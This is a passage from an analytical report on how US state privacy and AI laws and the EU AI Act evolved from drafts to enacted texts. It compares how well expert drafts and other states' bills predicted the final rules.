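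The political provisions depended more on events and changing attitudes. The insanity defence is the clearest case. The code excused people who could not control their conduct as well as those who could not understand that it was wrong. In 1982 a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity, and many states and the federal government then removed the part about control. An analyst who checked in 1981 which provisions had survived would have counted this one as a success.

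Sharing a vocabulary has not led states to adopt the same rules. Robinson and Williams (2017), in *Mapping American Criminal Law*, compared the 50 states, the District of Columbia and the federal system on a wide range of doctrines, and found few if any on which they come close to agreement. On most issues the jurisdictions fall into three to seven groups, and states within a group often differ in detail. Robinson also argues that decades of piecemeal amendments have harmed state codes more than the flaws in the original model did. The Model Penal Code was a fairly good guide to the terms a state would use in its next criminal law, but a poor guide to the rule it would choose on any particular question.

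## US state privacy and AI laws: the uniform act and the bills that states copied

When US states began to write general privacy laws, legislators could start from an expert draft, the Uniform Personal Data Protection Act, or from another state's bill, the Washington Privacy Act. The Uniform Law Commission (ULC) approved the uniform act in July 2021. The Washington bill passed the state senate but never became law there. Virginia adapted it in early 2021, and most states that passed privacy laws afterward modeled them on Virginia's.

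No state has enacted the uniform act. The number of states with other comprehensive privacy laws depends on whether one counts Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Byte Back (2026), a law-firm blog, lists 24 states, including Florida. *CCIA Report Highlights Expanding State Privacy Regulation* (Jones, 2026), a trade association's press release, gives 23. CodaMail's *US State Privacy Laws* explains that some counts leave Florida out. California has its own model, which leaves about 22 states with laws of the Washington and Virginia type, though some resemble it only loosely.

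### Two ways to regulate personal data

The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* (2021) sorts uses of personal data into three groups. "Compatible" uses, such as completing a purchase, preventing fraud and showing targeted advertising, need no consent because people would ordinarily expect them or would probably benefit substantially from them. "Incompatible" uses are unexpected and probably cause neither substantial harm nor substantial benefit, such as an app selling its users' data to firms that build new credit scores. For incompatible uses, the company must give notice and a chance to refuse, and needs signed consent if the data is sensitive. It may turn away customers who refuse. "Prohibited" uses are likely to cause specific and significant harm, or break other laws.

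Virginia's law instead gives people a list of rights over their data and gives companies a list of duties.

| Subject | Uniform act | Virginia and similar laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seeing and correcting one's data | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting one's data | No | Yes |
| Targeted advertising | Allowed without an opt-out | Consumers can opt out |
| Sensitive data | Signed consent for incompatible uses only | Consent before processing |
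| Risk assessments | Required | Required in most states |
| Small companies | Covered if they go beyond compatible uses | Mostly exempt |
| Industry codes | A company can comply by following a code that the attorney general recognises | Not part of the common model |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, no private lawsuits | Attorney general, no private lawsuits |

If a supermarket uses a customer's loyalty-card record to choose the advertisements she sees online, the uniform act only requires it to describe the practice in its privacy policy. Virginia's law lets her opt out of this use and have the record deleted. If the supermarket sells her named record to a marketing company, both texts usually let her refuse.

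The ULC's drafters deliberately chose a lighter text. Harvey Perlman, who chaired the drafting committee, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the committee changed course between its first and second drafts (*Skepticism clouds ULC's pitch for uniform state privacy legislation*). It reasoned that lower costs would let the act cover more businesses without much objection, and so protect consumers better overall.

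### Why the expert text lost

Virginia and Colorado had already enacted privacy laws by the time the ULC voted on its uniform act. The ULC began work in 2019 and planned to have the act ready for state legislatures in January 2022. In Virginia, a delegate introduced the bill on 20 January 2021 and both chambers had passed versions by 5 February, according to Inside Privacy's *Virginia Legislature Passes Comprehensive Privacy Law, the Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*. The governor signed it in early March. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report* on that year's Washington bill already described Virginia's law as enacted.

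Virginia drew on the Washington bill but did not copy it word for word. Libin, Marmor and Reynolds (2021), in *Virginia Poised to Enact Comprehensive Consumer Privacy Law*, also found ideas from California and the EU, and called the result "not a copycat". Inside Privacy considered the framework similar to Washington's. Marsden, a Virginia legislator, said in Government Technology's *Virginia Data Protection Proposal Will Land on Governor's Desk* that "we've improved on the Washington bill". He also thought other states might use Virginia's law as a template, which they did.

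The uniform act's structure was a second handicap. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Uniform Law Commission Finalizes Model State Privacy Law*, written in the month of the vote, warned that adoption could be slow because the act differed so much from the laws of California, Virginia and Colorado. This was a good forecast that anyone could have made by comparing the texts. For example, the act split the companies that control data into two kinds. Matt Schwartz, who coordinated a privacy fellowship at a foundation linked to the App Association, told IAPP that this would confuse businesses. The ULC also wanted states to enact the text unaltered. A legislator who liked most of Virginia's law could change the rest, but a Consumer Reports analyst doubted that anyone could take single pieces out of the uniform act, because they depended on one another.

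Consumer groups attacked the act almost immediately. Consumer Reports' *The Uniform Law Commission privacy model bill is a disaster* argued that enacting it could be worse than doing nothing. EFF, a digital rights group, called the act "weak, confusing, and toothless". The law professor Daniel Solove wrote in TeachPrivacy's *Critique of the ULC's Uniform Personal Data Protection Act* that no state should adopt any of it.

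Consumer groups' opposition cannot be the whole explanation, because they also fought bills that passed. Oklahoma enacted a bill that resembled Virginia's law even though the privacy group EPIC and Consumer Reports had written to legislators against it (EPIC, *Oklahoma, Alabama enact weak privacy laws*, 2026). EPIC had also given failing grades to eight of the 19 state privacy laws it reviewed in 2025.

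Opposition from officials and a lack of business support probably hurt the uniform act more. Consumer Federation of America's *LB 1188 Resources* (2022) quotes a March 2021 letter from the attorneys general of Connecticut and North Dakota, who led a national committee of attorneys general on internet privacy. They would have had to enforce the act, but they objected to its provisions on industry codes and enforcement and could not support the draft. A business-friendly act also needs businesses to ask for it, and BSA (2022), a software industry group, told the act's sponsor in Nebraska that it had already supported the laws in Colorado and Virginia. Nebraska's *LB1188 position letters* (2022) include one against the bill from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees brokerage firms.

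Legislators could also draw on each other's bills. Collin Walke, an Oklahoma representative who had sponsored a privacy bill, told IAPP that most of the lawmakers going to a national privacy meeting in September 2021 were discussing the same terms and provisions. Companies that already complied with one state's law had a reason to want the next one to match. Perlman also offered legislators uniformity, with 47 identical laws and three slightly different ones, but that would have required dozens of states to adopt an untried text.

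By late 2022, the uniform act had been introduced in three legislatures (Washington, D.C., Nebraska and Oklahoma) and passed in none, according to *The ULC's Mismatched Priorities Resulted in a Privacy Act* (Georgetown Law Technology Review). These introductions are weak evidence of demand for the act. In D.C., the person who submitted the bill had sat on the committee that wrote it (McKay 2021, *Uniform Personal Data Protection Act of 2021*).

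In Nebraska, Perlman's home state, the bill to adopt the uniform act died in April 2022, three months after its introduction, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2022). Two years later Nebraska enacted a privacy law that closely mirrored existing statutes in other states, according to JD Supra's *The Shifting Landscape of U.S. State Data Privacy Laws in 2024*. Oklahoma's legislature, which also had the uniform act before it earlier, did much the same in 2026.

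The ULC's drafters also misjudged why privacy bills were failing. In their introduction to the act, they wrote that bills had faltered outside California and Virginia because such laws cost businesses too much. Since then, 20 more states, not counting Florida, have enacted laws of that type. Exempting small firms seems to have reduced the cost enough for the bills to pass.

### How closely the states followed Virginia

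In August 2026, Solove, who had condemned the uniform act, reviewed the enacted laws in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* and found that they have more in common than not. Even so, most states have changed something. Louisiana's law uses size thresholds like California's, and Alabama's does not require risk assessments (Morgan Lewis, *New US State Consumer Privacy Laws*, 2026). IAPP's *Retrospective* (2024) describes Minnesota's law as extending the Washington model with several new requirements, and warns that the state laws might be starting to diverge.

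Vermont is a useful test because its legislators wanted a stronger law. In 2024 it almost became the first state to let individuals sue under a comprehensive privacy law, according to MultiState (2024), a firm that tracks state legislation. The law Vermont enacted in June 2026 leaves enforcement to the attorney general, as Virginia's does. But it applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of as few as 3,000 residents, limits data collection more strictly than the other laws of 2026, and requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. It also bans using location tracking within 1,850 feet of a healthcare facility to identify or contact people about their health data.

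A forecaster who had used Virginia's law to predict Vermont's would have got the list of rights, the opt-outs and the enforcer right, but missed most of what a company has to do differently in Vermont. The prediction would score well if measured by provisions, but would disappoint a compliance officer.

Massachusetts may depart further from the pattern by dropping one of its most stable parts, the exclusion of private lawsuits. In June 2026 the state's House voted 146–0 for a bill that allows them in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). Both chambers have now passed versions, and ACLU of Massachusetts' *Lawmakers should finish what they started* urges legislators to keep private lawsuits in the final text.

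States also change their laws after enacting them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* (2025) counts nine states that amended theirs in 2025, a year in which no new state passed one. MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that in September 2026, over the advertising industry's objections, Delaware banned the sale of sensitive data unless it is strictly necessary for something the consumer requested. Virginia's text predicted well what a state would first enact, but was less accurate about what the law would say three years later.

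### Colorado's AI act

As with the Washington Privacy Act, an AI bill failed in one state and a closely related one became law in another. The Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group, a bipartisan group of legislators from many states, met to develop common approaches to AI regulation. One of its organisers, Connecticut state senator James Maroney, sponsored a bill that passed the senate in 2024 but stalled in the house after the governor threatened a veto. Colorado's senate majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored a similar bill, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024.

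Colorado's act covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that help decide, for example, who gets a job, a loan or a home. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state law on such systems. Organisations using these systems would have had to run risk-management programmes and impact assessments.

The two histories then diverged. Virginia's legislature passed a similar but narrower bill in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, arguing that it would deter investment and cost jobs. No other state had enacted a comparable law by the end of 2025. Colorado postponed its own act from February to June 2026, then repealed it on 14 May 2026, before it had taken effect.

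Colorado's replacement law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences important decisions about consumers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), it requires transparency and documentation and gives consumers certain rights, such as human review. It drops the impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the changes to the report of a bipartisan Colorado committee, which took up the subject amid both worries about overregulation and Trump administration efforts to override state AI laws.

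The new law was due to start on 1 January 2027, but in late October 2026 its details were still unsettled. The attorney general had published interim draft rules on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The AI company xAI's lawsuit against the 2024 act could also delay its replacement.

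Connecticut enacted an AI law in 2026. According to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026), the law requires employers to disclose whether AI played a part in mass layoffs. A forecaster working from Colorado's 2024 text would not have predicted that requirement.

Business groups had supported Virginia's privacy law but criticised Colorado's AI act from the start. Polis had reservations when he signed the act and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) reports that legislators had been trying to revise it ever since, and quotes Rodriguez as saying he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". Legislators in other states had little reason to copy the act while Colorado was rewriting it.

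### Using one state's law to predict the next

A text that one legislature has already enacted usually predicts the next state's law better than an expert draft does. A prediction in January 2022 that each new privacy law would follow Virginia's outline would have been broadly right for 20 of the 21 states that have acted since, all but Florida, while a prediction based on the uniform act would have been wrong every time. The 20 are not independent successes, however, because the states were all copying from the same few texts.

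California does not fit this rule well. It enacted the first comprehensive privacy law in 2018, but by July 2025 no other state had passed one in the same style, according to Morgan Lewis' *State AGs Take the Lead on Privacy Enforcement as Federal Action Stalls* (2025). In January 2021 the rule would therefore have pointed to California's law, but the Washington bill, which no state had enacted, was a better guide to Virginia's law. After an early version of that bill passed the Washington senate, IAPP had described it as a new model for other states.

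One state's enactment is not enough to predict that other states will copy a law. Virginia's privacy law had business support and a second state followed it within months, while Colorado's AI act had neither advantage. It therefore makes sense to give a text some weight once one state enacts it and much more once a second state follows. This advice is based on only three texts and may not hold for the next subject that states legislate on.

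Virginia's law was much less useful for predicting whether and when a state would act. The table uses the yearly list in IAPP's *US State Privacy Laws Overview* and Jones's list for 2026, and counts Florida as having no comprehensive law.

| Year | States without a law in January | States that enacted one | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 47 | 2 | 4% |
| 2023 | 45 | 7 | 16% |
| 2024 | 38 | 7 | 18% |
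| 2025 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 2026 (to mid-November) | 31 | 4 | 13% |

Over the five years, a state without a law had about a 10% chance of enacting one in any given year (20 enactments in 192 state-years). The template hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, yet the number of enactments fell from seven to none. Oklahoma's House passed Walke's privacy bill by 85 votes to 11 in March 2021, the same month that Virginia's governor signed his state's law. Lobbyists stopped the bill in the Senate, and Oklahoma did not enact a privacy law until 2026. Perkins Coie's *Oklahoma and Alabama Headline a Busy Spring for Privacy Legislation* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 20 March.

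## The EU AI Act: from expert group to law

Virginia could adapt Washington's privacy bill, but the European Union had no comparable AI law to copy when it began work on one in 2018. It appointed an expert group, published a formal proposal in April 2021 and adopted the AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, in June 2024. The experts' work predicted the duties in the proposal well, and the proposal predicted the structure of the Act well, but neither covered general-purpose AI models, which the Act regulates. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems, days before the first of them were due to apply.

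### How the EU makes a law

As a rule, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law. The Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, and the elected European Parliament each take a position on the proposal. Negotiators from all three then negotiate a common text in closed meetings called trilogues. *Trilogues in EU Legislation* (Pierce, 2023) describes these as an informal mechanism. Both the Council and Parliament must approve the negotiated text. An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, as IRIS Merlin's *European Commission* notes in its summary of the AI proposal. A forecaster therefore usually has three official texts to work from before the final one, compared with two for a Chinese law.

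### The expert group's seven requirements

The Commission set up its 52-member High-Level Expert Group on AI in 2018. The group had a mandate but did not write an expert draft. Its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, published in April 2019, set out seven requirements that AI systems should meet, without articles or penalties. The Commission endorsed them the same month. In its proposal, *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021), the Commission traced the duties for high-risk systems to these guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tried out.

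| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Counterpart in the 2021 proposal |
| --- | --- |
| Human agency and oversight | Systems that people can oversee and stop (Art. 14) |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Arts. 9, 15) |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality rules for training data (Art. 10); privacy mostly left to existing law |
| Transparency | Documentation, logs and instructions for users (Arts. 11–13) |
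| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Art. 10); accessibility and diverse development teams voluntary |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct |
| Accountability | Quality management and documentation (Arts. 11, 17), but no right for individuals to complain |

Three of the guidelines' seven requirements became legal duties almost in full, three did so in part, and well-being stayed voluntary. The guidelines predicted scope less well, because they addressed all AI systems while the proposal imposed these duties only on high-risk ones. A company that used the guidelines to prepare for the law would have worked on the right duties, but for many systems that did not have to meet them.

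Much of this content was predictable, and the Commission noted that many public and private bodies had published similar principles. Because the Commission can propose laws, its endorsement of the principles was more informative than the list.

The group's second report, the Policy and Investment Recommendations of June 2019, was closer to a plan for legislation. It advised lawmakers to scale rules to risk, to ban mass scoring of individuals and not to give AI systems legal personality. It also favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. The 2021 proposal is consistent with this advice, except that it would have banned scoring only by public authorities.

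The 2019 guidelines also listed "critical concerns". Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, complained that it had meant to call them "red lines" and that industry members had objected. The concerns were biometric tracking, AI that people mistake for a human, citizen scoring, autonomous weapons and long-term risks. The Commission's proposal banned most live biometric identification by police in public places, required chatbots to identify themselves and banned citizen scoring by public authorities. It exempted military systems and had no rules on long-term risks. The Commission was therefore stricter on scoring and biometrics than the softened wording suggested.

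### The White Paper and Parliament's own draft

The Commission's White Paper of February 2020 set out policy options but contained no draft articles. It proposed requirements for high-risk AI on training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight. All of these became articles in the proposal 14 months later.

The White Paper was a worse guide to which systems would count as high-risk. It suggested that a system should normally qualify only if both its sector, such as health care or transport, and its use were risky. The Commission later replaced the sector test with a list of uses, alongside AI in products that already needed outside safety checks. The White Paper also proposed no list of banned practices, which became the strictest part of the law.

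The public consultation on the White Paper helped predict how high-risk systems would be assessed, which the paper had left fairly open. The Commission received 1,215 contributions, and more than half of the respondents with a view on enforcement wanted companies to assess their own high-risk systems, with official checks afterwards. The proposal took this approach for most of the listed uses but required outside assessment for remote biometric identification.

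Parliament cannot normally propose laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. In October 2020 it attached a complete draft regulation on the ethics of AI to such a request. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had promised to answer these requests with legislation, so this draft had more political weight than one written by an academic.

Parliament's draft listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, student assessment, lending and public decisions that affect people's rights. All four were in the Commission's list in some form. The Commission did not adopt the draft's European certificate of ethical compliance, and it left environmental sustainability to voluntary codes.

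Some ideas that the Commission left out came back later. Parliament's 2020 list included electoral campaigns. The 2021 proposal omitted them, but the final Act treats AI meant to influence votes as high-risk. The expert group had recommended assessing a system's effects on fundamental rights before development. The proposal did not require a separate assessment of these effects, but the Act requires one from some organisations that use high-risk systems. The older texts were therefore still useful after the proposal appeared, mainly as a list of what Parliament might try to restore.

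None of these documents helped much in predicting when legislation would come. Before she took office in December 2019, von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days. The White Paper appeared within that time, but the proposal came almost 17 months after she took office. One reason was that the Commission's internal reviewers rejected the impact assessment in December 2020 and accepted a revised version only the following March.

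Parliament's requests did not always lead to laws either. In October 2020, on the day it adopted the ethics draft, Parliament also adopted a draft regulation on civil liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission proposed a directive of a different design in 2022, then announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Looking only at the ethics draft would overstate how reliably Parliament's requests lead to laws.

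### Four versions of the Act

The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and Parliament in June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023. The act was signed on 13 June 2024, according to the official database EUR-Lex, nearly 38 months after the proposal. By comparison, China's personal information law took ten months from first official draft to adoption.

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 | Parliament, June 2023 | Act, June 2024 |
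| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of AI | Software made with techniques on a list | Systems with some autonomy that infer how to reach goals, using machine learning or logic-based methods | Machine-based systems with varying autonomy, close to the OECD's definition | Close to the OECD's definition, including the ability to infer |
| Prohibited practices | Four, including public social scoring and most live biometric identification by police | The same four, with private social scoring added and wider police exceptions | Longer list, with no police exceptions for live identification | Eight, with narrow police exceptions |
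| High-risk list | Certain regulated products, and uses in eight areas | Some police uses removed, life and health insurance added; exempts systems with a purely accessory role | Elections and large social media platforms' recommendations added; covers only systems with a significant risk | Eight areas, including insurance and elections; exempts some minor tasks |
| General-purpose models | No specific rules | High-risk duties for some general-purpose systems, after the Commission adapts them | Duties for all "foundation models" | Duties for all, with more for the most powerful |
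| Fundamental rights assessment | None | None | Nearly all organisations that use high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers |
| Highest fine | €30 million or 6% of turnover | Same, with a lower percentage for small firms | €40 million or 7% | €35 million or 7% |
| AI Office | None, only a board of national authorities | None, but a stronger board | Independent EU body | Part of the Commission, alongside a board of member states |
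| Start dates | Most rules after 24 months | Most rules after 36 months | Most rules after 24 months | Bans after 6 months, general-purpose models after 12, most rules after 24, AI in regulated products after 36 |

All four versions kept the risk tiers and the product-safety structure. Each text bans a few practices, puts most duties on high-risk systems and requires some disclosure from systems such as chatbots. High-risk systems must pass an assessment before sale and carry the CE mark, which the EU already used for toys and medical devices.

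Of the proposal's 85 articles, 84 have at least a partial counterpart in the Act. The exception is Article 4, which would have let the Commission update a list of AI techniques that was dropped when the definition of an AI system changed. About 80 of the Act's 113 articles have a counterpart in the proposal, though another reader might classify half a dozen differently.

| Official draft | Survival rate | Coverage rate |
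| --- | --- | --- |
| China's personal information bill, October 2020 | 99% | 95% |
| EU AI Act proposal, April 2021 | 99% | 71% |

In both cases lawmakers kept almost every subject covered by the first official text, but the EU added far more. At least 14 of the about 33 new articles deal with general-purpose models. Others let people complain to an authority or ask for an explanation of a decision, and some set rules for testing AI outside the laboratory.

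Another major reason for the high survival rate is that the proposal drew on existing EU product law. Roughly 30 of its 85 articles cover subjects such as certification bodies, importers and market inspections, which the EU already regulated in much the same way for other products. An expert in EU product law could have written most of these articles without reading anything about AI.

A word-by-word comparison of the proposal and the Act, *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2024), shows that lawmakers changed even the opening article, adding a statement of purpose about "human-centric and trustworthy" AI. The expert group had used these terms in 2019, and the proposal used them in its introduction but not in Article 1.

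The Act raised the highest fine in the 2021 proposal but lowered some others. According to JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation*, the 2021 text set the same maximum for breaking the data-quality rules as for using a prohibited system, €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover. The Act raised the limit for prohibited practices to €35 million or 7%, according to Mills (2026), *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, but reduced it to €15 million or 3% for the data rules. A company that trained a recruitment tool on poor data and relied on the 2021 text would have expected a maximum fine twice as high as the Act's. The Chinese rule of thumb, that the final law's top fine will be at least as high as the official bill's, holds here only for the highest tier.

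Comments on the proposal predicted several of the additions. An early briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, reported that experts and interested groups wanted a different definition of AI, more prohibited practices, and stronger enforcement and redress. The Act made all three changes. A forecaster could have learned from the critics which parts of the proposal were likely to change and in which direction, though the critics disagreed about how much.

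### How general-purpose models entered

The 2021 proposal classified an AI system by the purpose its maker intended. A language model that can draft a contract, write software and answer medical questions has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit this scheme well. A careful reader could have noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released.

The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text* (2021), circulated that November, added an article on general-purpose AI, mainly to clarify that supplying such a system would not in itself bring a company under the regulation. The Council reversed direction in its December 2022 position, which would have applied adapted high-risk duties to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Member states' ambassadors had approved that text on 18 November 2022, twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

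The subject was therefore already on the agenda when ChatGPT was released, but the release probably explains why the rules became so much more extensive. Parliament's June 2023 text imposed duties on every provider of a foundation model, however customers used the model. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on these models, and the negotiations nearly stalled.

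European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists the Act's separate chapter on general-purpose models among the changes that the Council and Parliament made. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and most must document their models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. A code of practice, drafted by appointed experts, sets out how companies can comply.

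A forecaster in late 2021 could reasonably have expected the final law to mention general-purpose AI. The separate chapter on it, the two levels of duty and the computing threshold would have been much harder to predict, and no official text had yet proposed them.

### Did the outcome lie between the two positions?

When two bodies must agree on a text, it is tempting to forecast something between their positions. For the AI Act this worked for six of ten contested rules:

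- Police use of live biometric identification in public: Parliament wanted a complete ban, and the Council wanted wide exceptions. The Act allows it to find certain victims, prevent serious threats and locate suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime.
- Emotion recognition: Parliament wanted to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. The Council had no such ban. The Act bans it in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.
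- Predicting whether a person will commit a crime: Parliament wanted a broad ban and the Council none. The Act bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality traits.
- Collecting faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases: only Parliament wanted to ban untargeted collection, and the Act does.
- Fundamental rights assessments: the Act requires them from fewer organisations than Parliament wanted, while the Council required none.
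- The highest fine: the fixed sum is halfway between the two positions, and the percentage is Parliament's.

Even here the range was often too wide to be useful. A police force that knew the rule would fall somewhere between a ban and broad permission still could not tell what it would be allowed to do. The Act ended up closer to the Council's position on policing and closer to Parliament's on fines and face databases. The policing outcome is perhaps unsurprising, because national governments run police forces and sit in the Council, but one law is not enough to establish a pattern.

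The other four rules each contained something that was in neither Parliament's nor the Council's position. The Act exempts systems from the high-risk category if they do one of four kinds of minor or preparatory task, unless they profile people. Neither institution had proposed this test or the computing threshold for models with systemic risk. Parliament had wanted an independent AI Office and the Council no office at all, but the negotiators put the office inside the Commission, the third institution at the talks. The bans took effect after six months, sooner than either side had proposed.

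The list of ten is a selection, so 60% is only a rough figure. It still suggests that the range between two positions works better for rules that differ by degree, such as the size of a fine or the breadth of a ban, than for rules where negotiators can invent a new category or give a task to someone else.

Positions also go out of date. The Council's official text dated from December 2022. By the time of the deal a year later, the three largest member states had taken a different position on foundation models. A forecaster who relied on the Council's text would have missed their objections, which they had made public weeks before the final talks.

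### How much Commission proposals usually change

The AI Act is a single case, but political scientists have tried to measure how much proposals change before adoption across many laws. *Legislative amendments and informal politics in the European Union* (Cross and Hermansson, 2017) compares Commission proposals with the resulting laws using minimum edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one text into another. *Tracking Amendments to Legislation with a Novel Minimum-Edit-Distance Algorithm* (Hermansson and Cross) describes the method, which works article by article and counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and words that change places.

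Cross and Hermansson found that amendments were more likely to succeed when the institutions negotiated informally, in trilogues. The political scientist Amie Kreppel found no robust effect in 2018, so the influence of trilogues on the amount of change remains uncertain. Even a firm finding would be of limited use to forecasters, because trilogues are now the normal way to agree on EU laws and so do not indicate which proposals will change a great deal.

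The AI Act grew considerably before it was adopted. The number of recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a law, rose from 89 to 180, and the number of annexes rose from 9 to 13. How much of the text changes doesn't necessarily show how much the law's effect changes. Lawmakers replaced the word "user" with "deployer" throughout, which adds many substitutions to an edit-distance score but changes hardly anyone's duties. Raising the top fine from €30 million to €35 million adds only one substitution, though it could cost a company another €5 million.

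Edit distance is therefore a good way to find the articles lawmakers worked on, but someone still has to read them. It also differs from a survival rate, which counts an article as surviving if it keeps its subject, even if negotiators replaced most of its words. Comparing one law's 99% survival rate with another's edit-distance score would make the first law's proposal look far more stable than it was.

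### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, before most of the AI Act applied, the Commission proposed amending it as part of a package of simplifications called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), entered into force on 27 July, six days before the main rules on high-risk systems were due to apply.

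| Subject | Act of 2024 | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Amended Act, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listed high-risk uses | From 2 August 2026 | After standards and guidance are ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | From 2 August 2027 | After standards and guidance are ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | From 2 August 2028 |
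| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
| Staff training in AI | Companies must try to ensure sufficient AI literacy | No duty on companies | Companies must support AI literacy but need not guarantee a level |
| Registering systems exempted from the high-risk rules | Required | Not required | Required, with less information |
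| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned, with exceptions, from 2 December 2026 |
| AI in machinery | Act applies directly | No change | Mostly moved to the EU's machinery rules |

The Commission's proposal again predicted the main change well, and this time even the final dates. It was less reliable on the details, because Parliament and the Council restored part of the training and registration duties that the Commission had wanted to remove and shortened the extra time for marking AI-generated content.

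They also added the two new bans in response to the spread of "nudification" apps. When Chinese lawmakers added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025, they imposed no specific duty on companies. The EU's late bans were equally topical, but violating them carries the Act's highest fines. Late additions are therefore not always just statements of support, particularly when few legislators would want to defend the banned conduct.

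The amendment also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising many systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect companies and fine them. A 2024 forecast that national authorities would supervise most AI systems was correct at the time, but would now be wrong about many of the best-known ones.

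Most of the Act stayed in place. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026) reports that the existing bans, the duties on general-purpose models and most transparency duties kept their dates. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU mainly gained time. That description fits the high-risk duties, whose content changed little, but it fits the new bans less well. The 16-month delay is also a real change for a company deciding when to spend money on compliance.

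For example, suppose an employer uses software to rank job applicants. A lawyer who read the newly signed Act in June 2024 could have advised that the software would be high-risk and that the main duties would start on 2 August 2026. That advice matched the text of the Act, but the duties did not apply on that date, so the predicted start date was wrong by at least 16 months.

The Council lost the argument over timing, but its position proved more realistic. In 2022 it had asked for 36 months before most rules applied, and the 2024 compromise gave 24 for the listed high-risk uses. The amended dates allow 40 months from the Act's entry into force for those uses and 48 months for AI in regulated products, both longer than the Council had asked for.

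Late technical standards helped cause the delay. Companies were supposed to use the standards to show that they complied, and the Commission had requested them from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. European Parliament Research records that the bodies missed a first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August. Forecasters therefore had months of evidence that the Act's timetable was in trouble before the Commission proposed a postponement, though none of that evidence was in the text of the law. The first standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026. The rest were still in development, so the new dates could move as well.

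## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI: drafts written by appointed experts

The AI Act set duties for companies that build general-purpose AI models but left most of the practical detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to write it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text appeared on 10 July 2025. The first draft covered every main subject of the final code, but the third was a better guide to how strict the rules would be.

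### A voluntary code with binding duties behind it

Companies choose whether to sign the code, but the duties behind it apply either way. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2024) explains that the code spells out the duties in Article 53 of the Act, for general-purpose models, and Article 55, for those with systemic risk. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a company that does not follow the code must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. However, all three drafts included a warning that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

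The final code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for the few companies whose models pose systemic risk.

### Thirteen experts and a deadline

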